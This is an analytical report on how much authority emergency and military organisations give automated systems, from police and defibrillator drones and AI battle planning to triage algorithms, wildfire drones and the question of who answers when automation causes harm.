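Many American police departments now send a drone to an emergency call before the first patrol car arrives. Typically, a department keeps drones ready around its area, and an officer operates them and streams live video to colleagues on their way, according to MITRE's *Drone as First Responder Programs* (2023). Chula Vista in California started the first such programme in 2018. Its drones have since responded to more than 20,000 calls and assisted in 3,038 arrests, according to NationGraph's *A Police Drone Can Reach a 911 Call in 64 Seconds*.

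Police departments differ in whether a person must consent to a drone's launch. Before a flight in Grand Chute, Wisconsin, a certified officer logs in, enters the address and reviews the flight path that the software proposes, according to DroneXL (2026). In Minnetonka, Minnesota, a drone can launch automatically from a rooftop when a call meets set criteria, and a pilot then flies it remotely, according to Hoodline's *Minnetonka's Rooftop Drone Squad Now Solves One in Five 911 Calls* (2026).

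BriefGlance's *Skydio's Drone System Hits 10M Calls, Reshaping 911 Response* reports that gunshot-detecting microphones can launch a drone before anyone calls 911. Automatic launching still seems to be the exception. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a guide for US police, describes it as the next step for their drone programmes. Police1 (2026) reports that the eight drones Dallas introduced in May 2026 are remotely operated.

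The drone usually decides very little on the way. A retired officer quoted in the FAA's *Drone Debrief* says it takes off and follows "a pre-programmed route to our call". Motorola Solutions, which sells such systems, says they can also steer around obstacles on their own. The software may choose when to leave and how to avoid obstacles, but people decide what to look at and what to do about it. Most of these flights go beyond the pilot's sight, which in the US requires the kind of waiver that the proposed Part 108 is meant to replace.

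### How fast is a drone?

Departments quote impressive response times, but the figures are hard to compare. NationGraph reports an average of 64 seconds in Montgomery County, Maryland, compared with a national average of about seven minutes for patrol cars. Chula Vista's average for its most urgent calls is 3.5 minutes. Hoodline reports that some of Minnetonka's flights arrive within 30 to 45 seconds.

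The comparison with patrol cars overstates the drones' advantage, because it sets drones from a few docks in one county against patrol cars across the whole country. At 45 miles per hour, a drone covers 0.8 miles in 64 seconds, so either most of those calls came from very near a dock, or timing began some time after the caller started to speak. A former officer in Pearland, Texas, makes a more useful comparison in the FAA's *Drone Debrief*. He says that drones there reach the scene three to six minutes before officers, though he founded the programme and the figure is his own.

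He also says that drones alone clear 24% to 25% of calls, meaning that no officer has to go. In Minnetonka, too, supervisors and pilots watch the video and help decide who should respond, if anyone. People still make this decision, but only because the drone got there first. Deciding to send nobody is riskier than launching a drone. An unnecessary flight wastes some battery, but a camera above a quiet house can't show that somebody inside is being beaten. If 1% of cleared calls were real emergencies, 10 in every 1,000 would get no help, and the department might never find out. It could check by sending officers to a random sample of calls it was about to clear.

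### Privacy and over-policing

DroneXL's *Drone as First Responder (DFR)* reports growing pushback against these programmes. One objection is that the drone's camera passes over the homes and gardens of people who have nothing to do with the call. Departments reply that they take privacy seriously. The LAPD's *Drone as First Responder* page says the programme "prioritizes the protection of individual privacy" and is meant to make the department more transparent. In Minnetonka, city leaders approved the drone policy after public comment.

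Such a promise is weaker than a limit that software enforces. A department could, for example, have software keep the camera pointed at the horizon until the drone reaches the address, and publish the route and reason for every flight. Automatic launching makes such limits more important, because when flights take no effort, it is tempting to fly to every noise complaint. Somebody could extend the launch criteria from shootings to loud parties by changing a setting, without public comment.

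The other objection is that drones will watch some neighbourhoods much more than others. Dallas used data on police and fire calls to choose its drone bases. This makes sense if the aim is to arrive quickly, but it puts the most drones over the areas with the most calls. Suppose one district makes 300 calls a month, another makes 100, and a drone flies to every call. If the pilot notices an unrelated minor offence on 2% of flights, police will record six in the first district and two in the second, even if people in both behave identically. If the department then places its next dock where it has recorded the most offences, the difference will grow.

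The police have a good justification for sending a drone when a resident has called for help. Officials in Minnetonka also argue that better information makes the encounter safer for residents as well as officers. For example, an officer who already knows that the reported gun is a garden hose is less likely to shoot anyone. The justification is much weaker when a gunshot detector prompts the flight, because nobody asked for the drone and the authorities choose which streets get the microphones.

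### Defibrillators by air

Swedish researchers have measured their drones' results much more carefully than most police departments have measured theirs. In the 2023 study by Schierbeck and colleagues, five drones covered an area with about 200,000 inhabitants from April 2021 to May 2022.

| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Alerts for suspected cardiac arrest | 211 |
| Drone took off | 72 |
| Drone delivered an AED | 58 |
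| Researchers could compare arrival times | 55 |
| Drone arrived before the ambulance | 37 |
| Patient had a cardiac arrest that the crew treated | 18 |
| Bystander attached the AED before the ambulance came | 6 |
| AED gave a shock | 2 |
| Patient survived for 30 days | 1 |

The drones flew to 34% of the alerts and arrived before the ambulance in 18%. When they arrived first, their median lead was 3 minutes and 14 seconds, up from 1 minute and 52 seconds in the group's first pilot study, *Automated external defibrillators delivered by drones to patients*.

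Giving the drones more authority would have prevented few of the 139 cancellations. Bad weather stopped 26% of the flights, and others failed because of tall buildings, darkness or technical faults. The dispatch centre called off 19%. But 22% failed because air traffic control was closed and nobody could approve the flight, which is a serious weakness of action by consent. Drones able to detect and avoid other aircraft well enough to fly without a controller's approval might have made about 30 more flights.

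Drones are also useful only where ambulances are slow. *Mapping the research landscape of UAV- and eVTOL-enabled emergency medical services* reports that drones in the Danish city of Aalborg delivered an AED in all 16 eligible cases, but their median response time was 4 minutes and 47 seconds, compared with 3 minutes and 25 seconds for ambulances. Software can estimate both arrival times faster than a dispatcher deciding whether to send a drone. UHN Research's *Help from Above* describes a Canadian team that trained software to make this decision and tested it in simulations. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that such a model could cut the median response time from 5.8 to 3.9 minutes with up to 30% fewer drone flights.

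Somebody has to fetch the AED after the drone delivers it. For *Dispatcher referral of bystanders to retrieve drone-delivered automated external defibrillators* (2026), Schierbeck, Nord and colleagues listened to recordings of 123 calls in which the drone had arrived first. Bystanders gave chest compressions in 62 of them, but dispatchers told the caller to fetch the AED in only 30. In mid-2022, the dispatch centre introduced a 20-minute online course, instructions at every desk and a colleague who reminded dispatchers about the drone. The share of callers sent to fetch the AED rose from 32% to 58%.

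Press coverage of the project and other things also changed over the same period, so the training may not explain all of the improvement. Dispatchers also had a good reason for some of their silence, because a bystander who is alone with the patient has to stop compressions to fetch the AED, and researchers don't know whether continuing compressions or fetching the AED matters more. In all, four of the 62 patients got a shock from an AED delivered by drone. *Deployment, dispatch, and delivery*, a review of the field, concludes that evidence about survival is still limited.

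### What European law will require

The EU AI Act classes software as high-risk if it is meant to evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set priorities among them, or triage emergency patients. The Copenhagen alerts and the Swedish ranking software both seem to fit this description, even though a person made the final decision in each trial. The Act is right to cover rankings, because they can do harm even when they are only advice.

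Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

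These provisions of the Act do not require a person to approve each action. Software that sent an ambulance and let a dispatcher recall it could comply, whereas the US counter-drone rule would not allow a jammer to work that way. The Act is looser because it covers so many uses, and how strict the oversight must be depends on the risk, the setting and how autonomous the system is.

The power to override doesn't help with a low-ranked call that the dispatcher never opens. A strict regulator could interpret the duty to notice malfunctions as requiring random checks of low-ranked calls, though the article doesn't mention such checks. The only kind of misplaced trust it mentions is automation bias, which means relying on a system too much. Dispatchers in Copenhagen relied on the software too little, and a warning about automation bias might have made them ignore even more of its correct alerts.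 The duty to make sure they understood the system would have been more useful.

The Act may not cover the Swedish drones' launch rule, which checked how the dispatch centre had coded the call and whether the address was in the right area. The Act isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people. A fixed rule that launches an aircraft could therefore be exempt from duties that apply to a learned model that only displays a warning.

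None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law published in July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have the technical standards and guidelines first. This is reasonable, because it is hard to design a product that people can "effectively oversee" until somebody specifies how to test for that.

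Software already in use may get longer to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amended Act keeps a grace period for existing systems. As originally passed, the Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make such systems comply. If that date still stands, a dispatch centre that installs ranking software in 2027 could use it for about three years before the software had to meet the requirements on human oversight.

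## Tactical choices in air battle, casualty triage and wildfire trials

Software that ranks emergency calls makes one judgement about each patient, while a tactical plan combines many, such as which aircraft to send, by what route and with what support. Edwards names tactical recommendations to first responders as one of his three examples of actionable authority, but much of the recent testing has been military. The US Air Force has compared software with human planners, and DARPA has studied when medics would let an algorithm choose whom to treat. A civilian contest, XPRIZE Wildfire, goes further by requiring machines to find and put out a fire by themselves.

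### Ten plans in eight seconds

In April 2025, the Air Force began a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Over two weeks, software developers build planning tools, and air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, try them out. US and Canadian personnel took part in the first experiment, according to Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025). The Air Force claimed that AI made planning seven times faster in that experiment without adding mistakes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

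The task in DASH 2, held in July 2025, was to choose the best available weapon for a target. Six companies and one military team built tools after watching crews work unaided. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, who sits on the team that runs DASH, said the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while a crew produced three in 16 minutes. At those rates, the software was about 400 times as fast per plan.

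Some of the software's plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. An officer who didn't know the weapon well could easily approve such a plan. Claude blamed the two-week schedule and expected the software to improve, but he wanted a human in the loop for the foreseeable future.

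The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gave a more positive account, describing the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". It also reported a case in which 70% of the recommendations were valid, and said that one adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. Claude and the department could both be right, because human crews also write unworkable plans.

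The 400-fold figure leaves out the time a person needs to check the plans. If an officer takes two minutes over each, ten plans take her 20 minutes, longer than the crew needed to write three from scratch. She saves time only if she stops at the first plan that looks workable. Let *v* be the share of plans that would work and *m* the chance that she misses the fault in one that wouldn't. If she never rejects a good plan,

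*share of approved plans that are faulty = (1 − v)m ÷ (v + (1 − v)m).*

| Plans that would work | Faults she misses | Approved plans that are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Half | 18% |
| 70% | One in five | 8% |
| 90% | Half | 5% |
| 97% | Half | 2% |

Better software and a more expert officer both help, but subtle faults like the infrared weapon in cloud make *m* large. More plans don't help her once she has found a good one. Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Checking all the solutions to one problem would take her ten hours, so the software would have to choose which few she saw.

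### 97% against 48%

In DASH 3, in September 2025, operators from the US, Canada and Britain had to produce whole plans, with routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft, for problems that ranged from an airstrike to the protection of a disabled Navy vessel. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that software generated plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

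The conditions suited the software. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, described them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. The operators had about 20 pages of briefing to read beforehand, which they often forgot or misremembered under pressure. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company with the best tool had prepared every spreadsheet and translated the written briefing for its software.

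The comparison still has some value, because real battles also overload people with unfamiliar information, and software that stores every missile's range would be most useful then. But it isn't evidence that experienced planners working on familiar problems get half their plans wrong.

The 97% figure is also the best result from several tools, so some of it may be luck. If seven equally good tools each wrote 30 plans and had a true success rate of 85%, the highest score would average about 93%. The other tools' rates would show how much of the lead was real, but Henley gives only the best rate.

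The Air Force judged the plans itself, and no aircraft flew them, so "viable" meant that evaluators thought a plan would work. Hiding the source of each plan from the evaluators would have made their verdict more convincing, but neither account mentions this.

The weakness that Claude described in DASH 2 had shown up in bad weather, and DASH 3 did little to test whether developers had fixed it. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced some of its effects by hand, such as a closed airfield or a delay. A tool could therefore score 97% in DASH 3 and still send an infrared weapon into cloud.

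Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations (incorrect or irrelevant AI output), but he told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Using the plans as a starting point seems reasonable, provided the person building on them can tell which parts are wrong.

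### Three steps out of thirteen

Generating a plan is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that people can carry out. If software performed each step correctly 97% of the time, its errors were independent and nobody corrected them, 67% of the resulting plans would be free of error.

In May 2026, the Air Force began to join these steps together in an experiment called MASH, in which tools from different companies passed their results to one another. One tool suggested what could be done about a target, a second ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and a third added the support they would need. Captain Adam Sochia, quoted in Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, said that with the software his team completed five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier.

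Sochia's team had also practised for a week, so the result may not be due to the software alone. The operators were giving feedback to developers sitting behind them, which helps improve a tool but makes the operators less independent judges of it. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reported that analysts were still working on the data, and that early trends showed much faster decisions. Neither account gives the share of plans that would have worked, which matters more here than in the single-step experiments because an error in the first tool's output can ruin every later step.

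The Air Force held another round in July 2026, and *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Henley, U.S. Air Force, 2026) describes two improvements in the design. In the scenarios, the rules of engagement changed while the crew was working, so a tool could not rely on a briefing prepared in advance. Researchers also compared runs with and without the companies' software in real time. However, veterans at the host squadron wrote the scenarios, and the squadron's commander was enthusiastic about the results. Scenarios from an outside group would be a stronger test.

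The software has had no authority to act in any of these experiments. Ohlund pointed out that even an air battle manager can't order a space or cyber operation, and instead prepares a "menu of decisions" for a commander. He now wants to give operators ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. That would be more realistic, but a figure like 97% would be harder to interpret because evaluators could reasonably disagree about which plans were good.

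### A medic described by numbers

In 2022 DARPA launched In the Moment, a programme on problems that have no right answer. Its main example is battlefield triage, in which a medic with too little time and equipment chooses whom to treat first. According to DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024), the programme supports algorithms that people would trust to make such decisions independently. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the contractors, says the second phase, which began in April 2025, aims at "human-off-the-loop delegation", in which nobody would approve or supervise the algorithm's choices.

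If experts disagree about whom to treat, researchers can't score an algorithm by counting its correct answers. DARPA (2022) proposed giving the same hard scenarios to trusted people and to the algorithm, then checking where its answers fell among theirs. For this comparison, researchers describe each decision-maker by measurable attributes. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) drew its attributes from earlier research and interviews with triage experts, and built scenarios in which each choice showed a high or low level of one attribute. *ALIGN* (2025) lists the six attributes as attention to protocol, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism.

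Changing a model's attribute settings can change which patient it treats first. In one example in *ALIGN*, a language model set to a high level of moral desert chose to treat a thief after the person who had tried to stop the thief, on the grounds that this person had more "moral merit".

Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* how to measure the match between a medic and an algorithm. One attribute they use is the priority a medic gives to saving as many lives as possible. A medic who scores high on this might treat several moderately injured patients instead of one who is severely wounded. Another attribute is the priority given to patients likely to function well after treatment.

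Each person answers questions about imaginary casualties, and the researchers turn the answers into a probability distribution. They prefer a distribution to an average because it also shows how consistent the person is. In an earlier test, algorithms that the researchers had designed to match a single-number target perfectly scored only 0.3 to 0.5 out of 1.

They compare the two distributions using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can be written as

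*D = ½ Σ P log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q ÷ M), with M = ½(P + Q).*

*P* is the medic's distribution, *Q* is the algorithm's and *M* is their average. The sums run over all possible choices. *D* is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. In a simplified case with two choices, a medic might favour the larger group of patients 80% of the time. An algorithm that did so 60% of the time would have a divergence of 0.03, and one that did so 20% of the time would have a divergence of 0.28.

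In this simple form, the measure compares how often the medic and the algorithm favour the larger group, but not in which cases. Both might favour it in eight cases out of ten, but if each chose the single patient in different cases, they would disagree about four of the ten and their divergence would still be 0. Researchers would need to compare the choices case by case to find such disagreements.

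### Would medics hand over the decision?

Cohn and colleagues tested whether a closer match makes people more willing to delegate. They showed participants the decisions of an unnamed decision-maker, without revealing whether it was a person or a machine, and asked how much they trusted it and whether they would let it make similar decisions. In the first full test, with 32 military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics, a closer match did not significantly predict trust for either attribute.

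The researchers thought they had asked too few questions, about 12 per attribute, and that the scenarios were unclear. For the next study, they added a score for the severity of each patient's injuries and showed participants the options the decision-maker had rejected. They also cut each scenario to six questions and tried a new way of building distributions from few answers. This time, a closer match on saving lives predicted trust and delegation, but the results for later quality of life remained weak or inconsistent.

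Cohn and colleagues then rescored the second study by comparing each person's answers with those of a larger group, and the match predicted trust better. This is promising, but they developed the new scoring after seeing where the old one had failed, so it could be fitting chance patterns in the data and needs testing on new participants.

Later results from the programme are more favourable. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports on 64 military medical staff, most of them probably combat medics, since these made up 52 of the 75 people recruited. Participants chose a matched algorithm over an unadjusted one 85% of the time. But match and trust were only weakly correlated (0.22 and 0.23), so the match accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings.

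These results are compatible. When a medic has to pick one of two algorithms, even a slight preference settles the choice, while a trust rating also reflects how cautious she is and how hard the case seems. The medics did not have the option of keeping the decision themselves, so the 85% figure doesn't mean that 85% of them would let an algorithm decide. In October 2025, the UK government used the programme's methods in trials at bases in Colchester and Brize Norton to study delegation among its own military medics.

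### Trusted by the medic, or fit for the patient

In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024) presents the match score as a way to establish "appropriate trust" in algorithms. The experiments tested whether the score predicts trust. Whether that trust is appropriate depends on patient outcomes, and a medic's willingness to delegate is poor evidence of those.

An algorithm could share a medic's priorities exactly but misread a patient's condition in one case out of ten. If she saw six of its decisions, there would be a 53% chance that none contained a misreading. She would then reasonably prefer it to a more careful algorithm with slightly different priorities, even though it would misread the condition of about 20 out of 200 casualties.

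Matching an algorithm to a medic can sometimes be harmful. McVay and colleagues measured, among other attributes, how strongly a medic favours casualties from his or her own unit. An algorithm matched to a medic with a strong preference would leave casualties from other units waiting, and the medic might trust it more for doing so. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. Researchers have good reason to study this preference, because some medics may have it, but an army shouldn't copy it into software. Medical commanders could decide beforehand which attributes an algorithm may take from its user.

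Some triage decisions do have a right answer. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) describes triage of critical casualties as a field in which experts will disagree. They may well disagree about which of two dying patients to treat first, but they would agree to treat massive bleeding before a broken finger. Researchers could first test an algorithm on the clear cases and count its errors, then use matching only for the cases that divide experts.

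Matching would then be valuable. A medic with 30 casualties can't make every decision herself, and she would sensibly prefer to leave some to a colleague who shares her priorities. The UK government expects that greater confidence in delegating could let medics triage larger groups. McVay and colleagues also found that people's measured attributes predicted the order in which they treated patients in virtual reality, so the questions seem to capture something about behaviour as well as opinions. A competent, well-matched algorithm might do better than an exhausted medic, but an experiment would have to compare how patients fared under each, at least in simulation, to show that.

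### One fire to put out, others to leave alone

XPRIZE Wildfire makes success much easier to judge. In the contest's autonomous response track, a team's system must find and put out a high-risk fire in an area of 1,000 square kilometres within ten minutes, without human help. It must also leave decoy fires alone. Judges can see which fires are still burning, so they don't need to assess whether a plan would have worked or whether anyone trusted it.

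The distances make this hard. If the area is a square, each side is about 32 kilometres long, and a base in the centre is 22 kilometres from the corners. A drone flying at 40 metres per second would take more than nine minutes to reach a corner, leaving about 40 seconds to detect the fire, choose it over the decoys and put it out. With four bases, each in the middle of a quarter of the square, the longest flight takes under five minutes.

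An operator would then have time to look at a camera image while the drone was on its way and take 30 seconds to decide whether it showed a campfire or the start of a wildfire. Designers have to exclude her because of the contest's rules, not because of the ten-minute limit. A fire service that bought such a system could include her without slowing the drone, as long as the drone took off before she answered and needed her consent only to drop its water.

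The decoys test whether a system can hold back, but mistaking a wildfire for a decoy is more serious than dropping water on a campfire, because the wildfire keeps growing. A fire service might therefore want a system that acts when in doubt. That changes if the drone carries only one load of water, because dropping it on a campfire could leave none for the real fire.

A single success would say little about reliability. With one real fire and three decoys, a system picking at random would be right a quarter of the time. A system would need 29 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in ten attempts, and lighting that many fires for every team would be expensive.

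Even 29 successes might not predict how the system would perform in a bad fire season. Organisers have to light test fires when and where crews can contain them if the machines fail. The most dangerous wildfires spread on hot, dry days with strong winds, which ground some drones, scatter the water that others drop and carry embers that start new fires. A responsible fire service would not allow a test on a day like that, so the system would probably first face those conditions in a real emergency.

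## Who answers for an action taken within the limits

A firefighting drone could stay within its permitted area and altitude and still drop water on a walker hidden from its camera by smoke. The operator never saw him, the engineers had never heard of that hillside, and the official who set the limits was thinking of fires in general. They could all truthfully say they did not decide to hit him, but he would not have been injured without the work of every one of them.

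### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can fairly answer for the harm a machine does. In his account, a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means she knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible because everybody knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

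Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine keeps learning. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that chooses its path using stored pictures of the ground it has crossed and records of how hard each stretch was. When it drives into a hole, it is acting on experience it gathered on Mars. The operator didn't tell it to go there, and the programmer's algorithm was sound. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some mistakes, so its maker can't promise to prevent them all. Matthias concludes that neither the operator nor the programmer had enough control to be blamed. He argues that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

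Most of the collision avoidance systems described earlier follow fixed rules, so this argument doesn't apply to them directly. But Matthias also points out that people can't supervise a machine that knows more than they do or reacts faster than they can. The operator with 4 seconds to stop a drone in haze is in that position, whether or not the drone learns.

One reply is that Matthias overlooks the control people have when they approve a system's use. Suppose a manufacturer tells a police force that its drones will injure someone on the ground about once in 50,000 flights, and the force plans 20,000 flights a year. The police chief can't know which flight will go wrong, but she can expect an injury about every two and a half years. If she approves the flights, she accepts that risk on behalf of the people below, and they can fairly ask her why.

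Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge of this kind because it doesn't guarantee that the machine will avoid errors. But a haulage company that sends out lorries with worn brakes doesn't know which one will crash either, and few people would excuse it for that. Matthias allows that a company might be responsible for selling self-learning lifts without proper warnings, though he treats this as a separate matter. This kind of responsibility seems central when people delegate authority to a machine, because somebody decided to delegate it.

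Even so, there isn't always someone to blame. If the chief weighed the risk carefully and the flights save many more people than they hurt, she did nothing wrong, though she still owes the injured person an explanation and her force probably owes him money. Accidents that were nobody's fault were common long before machine learning. It is more troubling when nobody weighed the risk because the chief, the manufacturer and the author of the limits each assumed that another had done it.

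### The moral crumple zone

In practice, blame tends to fall on the nearest operator, even one with little control over what happened, as *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes. This protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, but those on this aircraft had not yet been replaced.

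Elish observes that an autopilot is certified as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Certification doesn't cover whether a startled pilot can do so. If the handover fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can have failed. Operating limits could have the same effect. If a fire service approves a drone as "safe within these limits under supervision", people will tend to treat any accident within the limits as a failure of supervision.

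Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians had almost no way to see that anything was wrong, and because investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the public heard about the accidents, nearly two years after the first overdose. If she is right, operators are in most danger of unfair blame in the first days after an accident, when reporters can name a person but engineers haven't yet explained what went wrong with the machine. Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often operators are unfairly blamed.

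### Uber's safety driver

Elish opened her article with a crash that had not yet led to a prosecution. On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, employed by Uber to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The times below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

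| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at about 45 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | Changes the classification several times | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an imminent collision but holds back emergency braking | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holds back emergency braking | Looks up |
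| 0.02 | Still holds back emergency braking | Starts to steer |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its drivers had sometimes encountered people crossing outside a crosswalk.

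Uber's engineers had delayed emergency braking by one second so that the car would not brake violently at false alarms and the driver would have time to take over. After that second, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent a collision, not to make one less severe. By a rough calculation, full braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 10 and 20 mph. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Simulations by Volvo, which built the car, suggested that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

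The car stayed within its operating limits. It was on its approved route and within the speed limit, and it left the emergency to Vasquez, as its designers had specified.

The NTSB named the driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers as contributing causes. Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car, and it rarely checked the recordings from the camera pointed at the driver.

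Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). The authorities say she was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she was reading work messages while the show played on a different phone. The prosecutor told the judge that she "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that a crash was bound to happen once Uber had left her alone in the car.

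Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part, because she wasn't watching the road and, unlike an operator with 4 seconds to react, could probably have prevented the death. But her distraction was predictable. The NTSB calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. If a company has 100 such cars on the road and each driver looks away 5% of the time, an average of five are unsupervised at any moment. A company that knows this and relies on the driver alone has in effect chosen to run cars without supervision.

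Her guilt doesn't reduce Uber's, since two parties can each be fully at fault for the same death, but only she was convicted. The conviction may persuade other safety drivers to put their phones away, but it could not have changed how the software dealt with jaywalkers. Uber made that change itself, and Fortune reports that the company told investigators its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Civil courts can hold companies to account, but US law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in a suit for damages, so a victim's lawyers have to establish the same facts again.

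### Tracking and tracing

Human control may require more than a person in the driver's seat. Campaigners and diplomats had called for "meaningful human control" over weapons for years without settling what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for it, which they call tracking and tracing.

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The test, adapted from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is what the system would do if the facts were different. Suppose a commander would call off an attack if children were near the target. The system must correctly detect whether children are there and change its behaviour accordingly.

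Good results don't prove that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Uber's software failed in a similar way. The human reason was to avoid hitting people, but the car's prediction depended on whether the software could classify Herzberg consistently.

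Tracing means people can follow the outcome back to at least one human who understood the system and could fairly take responsibility. That person need not have been in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but he is responsible because he chose to drink before driving. Similarly, pilots must check before a flight that their equipment will let them do their duty. If a pilot checked properly but could not have found the fault, responsibility moves back to the inspectors or designers, who must also make such checks possible.

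The number of people in the loop does not determine whether these conditions are met. Auto GCAS acts for an unconscious pilot, but its designers accounted for fighter pilots' reasons for flying low on purpose and can explain why it waits so long to act. There is a good case that it is under meaningful human control, although nobody approves the manoeuvre. By contrast, the Patriot crews of 2003 had little real control, although they were at their consoles.

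The theory is less helpful about whose reasons the system should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. A drone that photographed every protester for a vindictive police chief could track her reasons perfectly. Organisations could also abuse the tracing condition by appointing a supervisor in name only, since it requires just one responsible human. A supervisor with only 4 seconds to act would not satisfy the theory, because she lacks the capacity to respond, but a hurried inspector might still accept the arrangement.

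### Can a supervisor step in?

Most rules on human oversight assume that a trained, attentive person will notice when the machine goes wrong. Psychologists have tested this assumption many times. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. More automation improved performance and reduced workload as long as the machine worked. When it failed, people with more automation did worse and understood the situation less well.

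The drawback was most likely to appear when the machine went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action, which is the start of the Decide stage in Edwards's terms. A supervisor may therefore begin to lose control when the software starts recommending actions, before anyone authorises it to act.

More automation can still be safer overall. Suppose software handles 1,000 decisions and gets 10 wrong. With light automation, people miss 2 of those errors and make 30 mistakes of their own in the other 990 decisions, for a total of 32. With heavy automation, they miss 5 of the software's errors and make 10 mistakes of their own, for a total of 15. Heavy automation cuts total mistakes by more than half, but it more than doubles the number of software errors that a supervisor fails to catch, and she is likely to be blamed for those.

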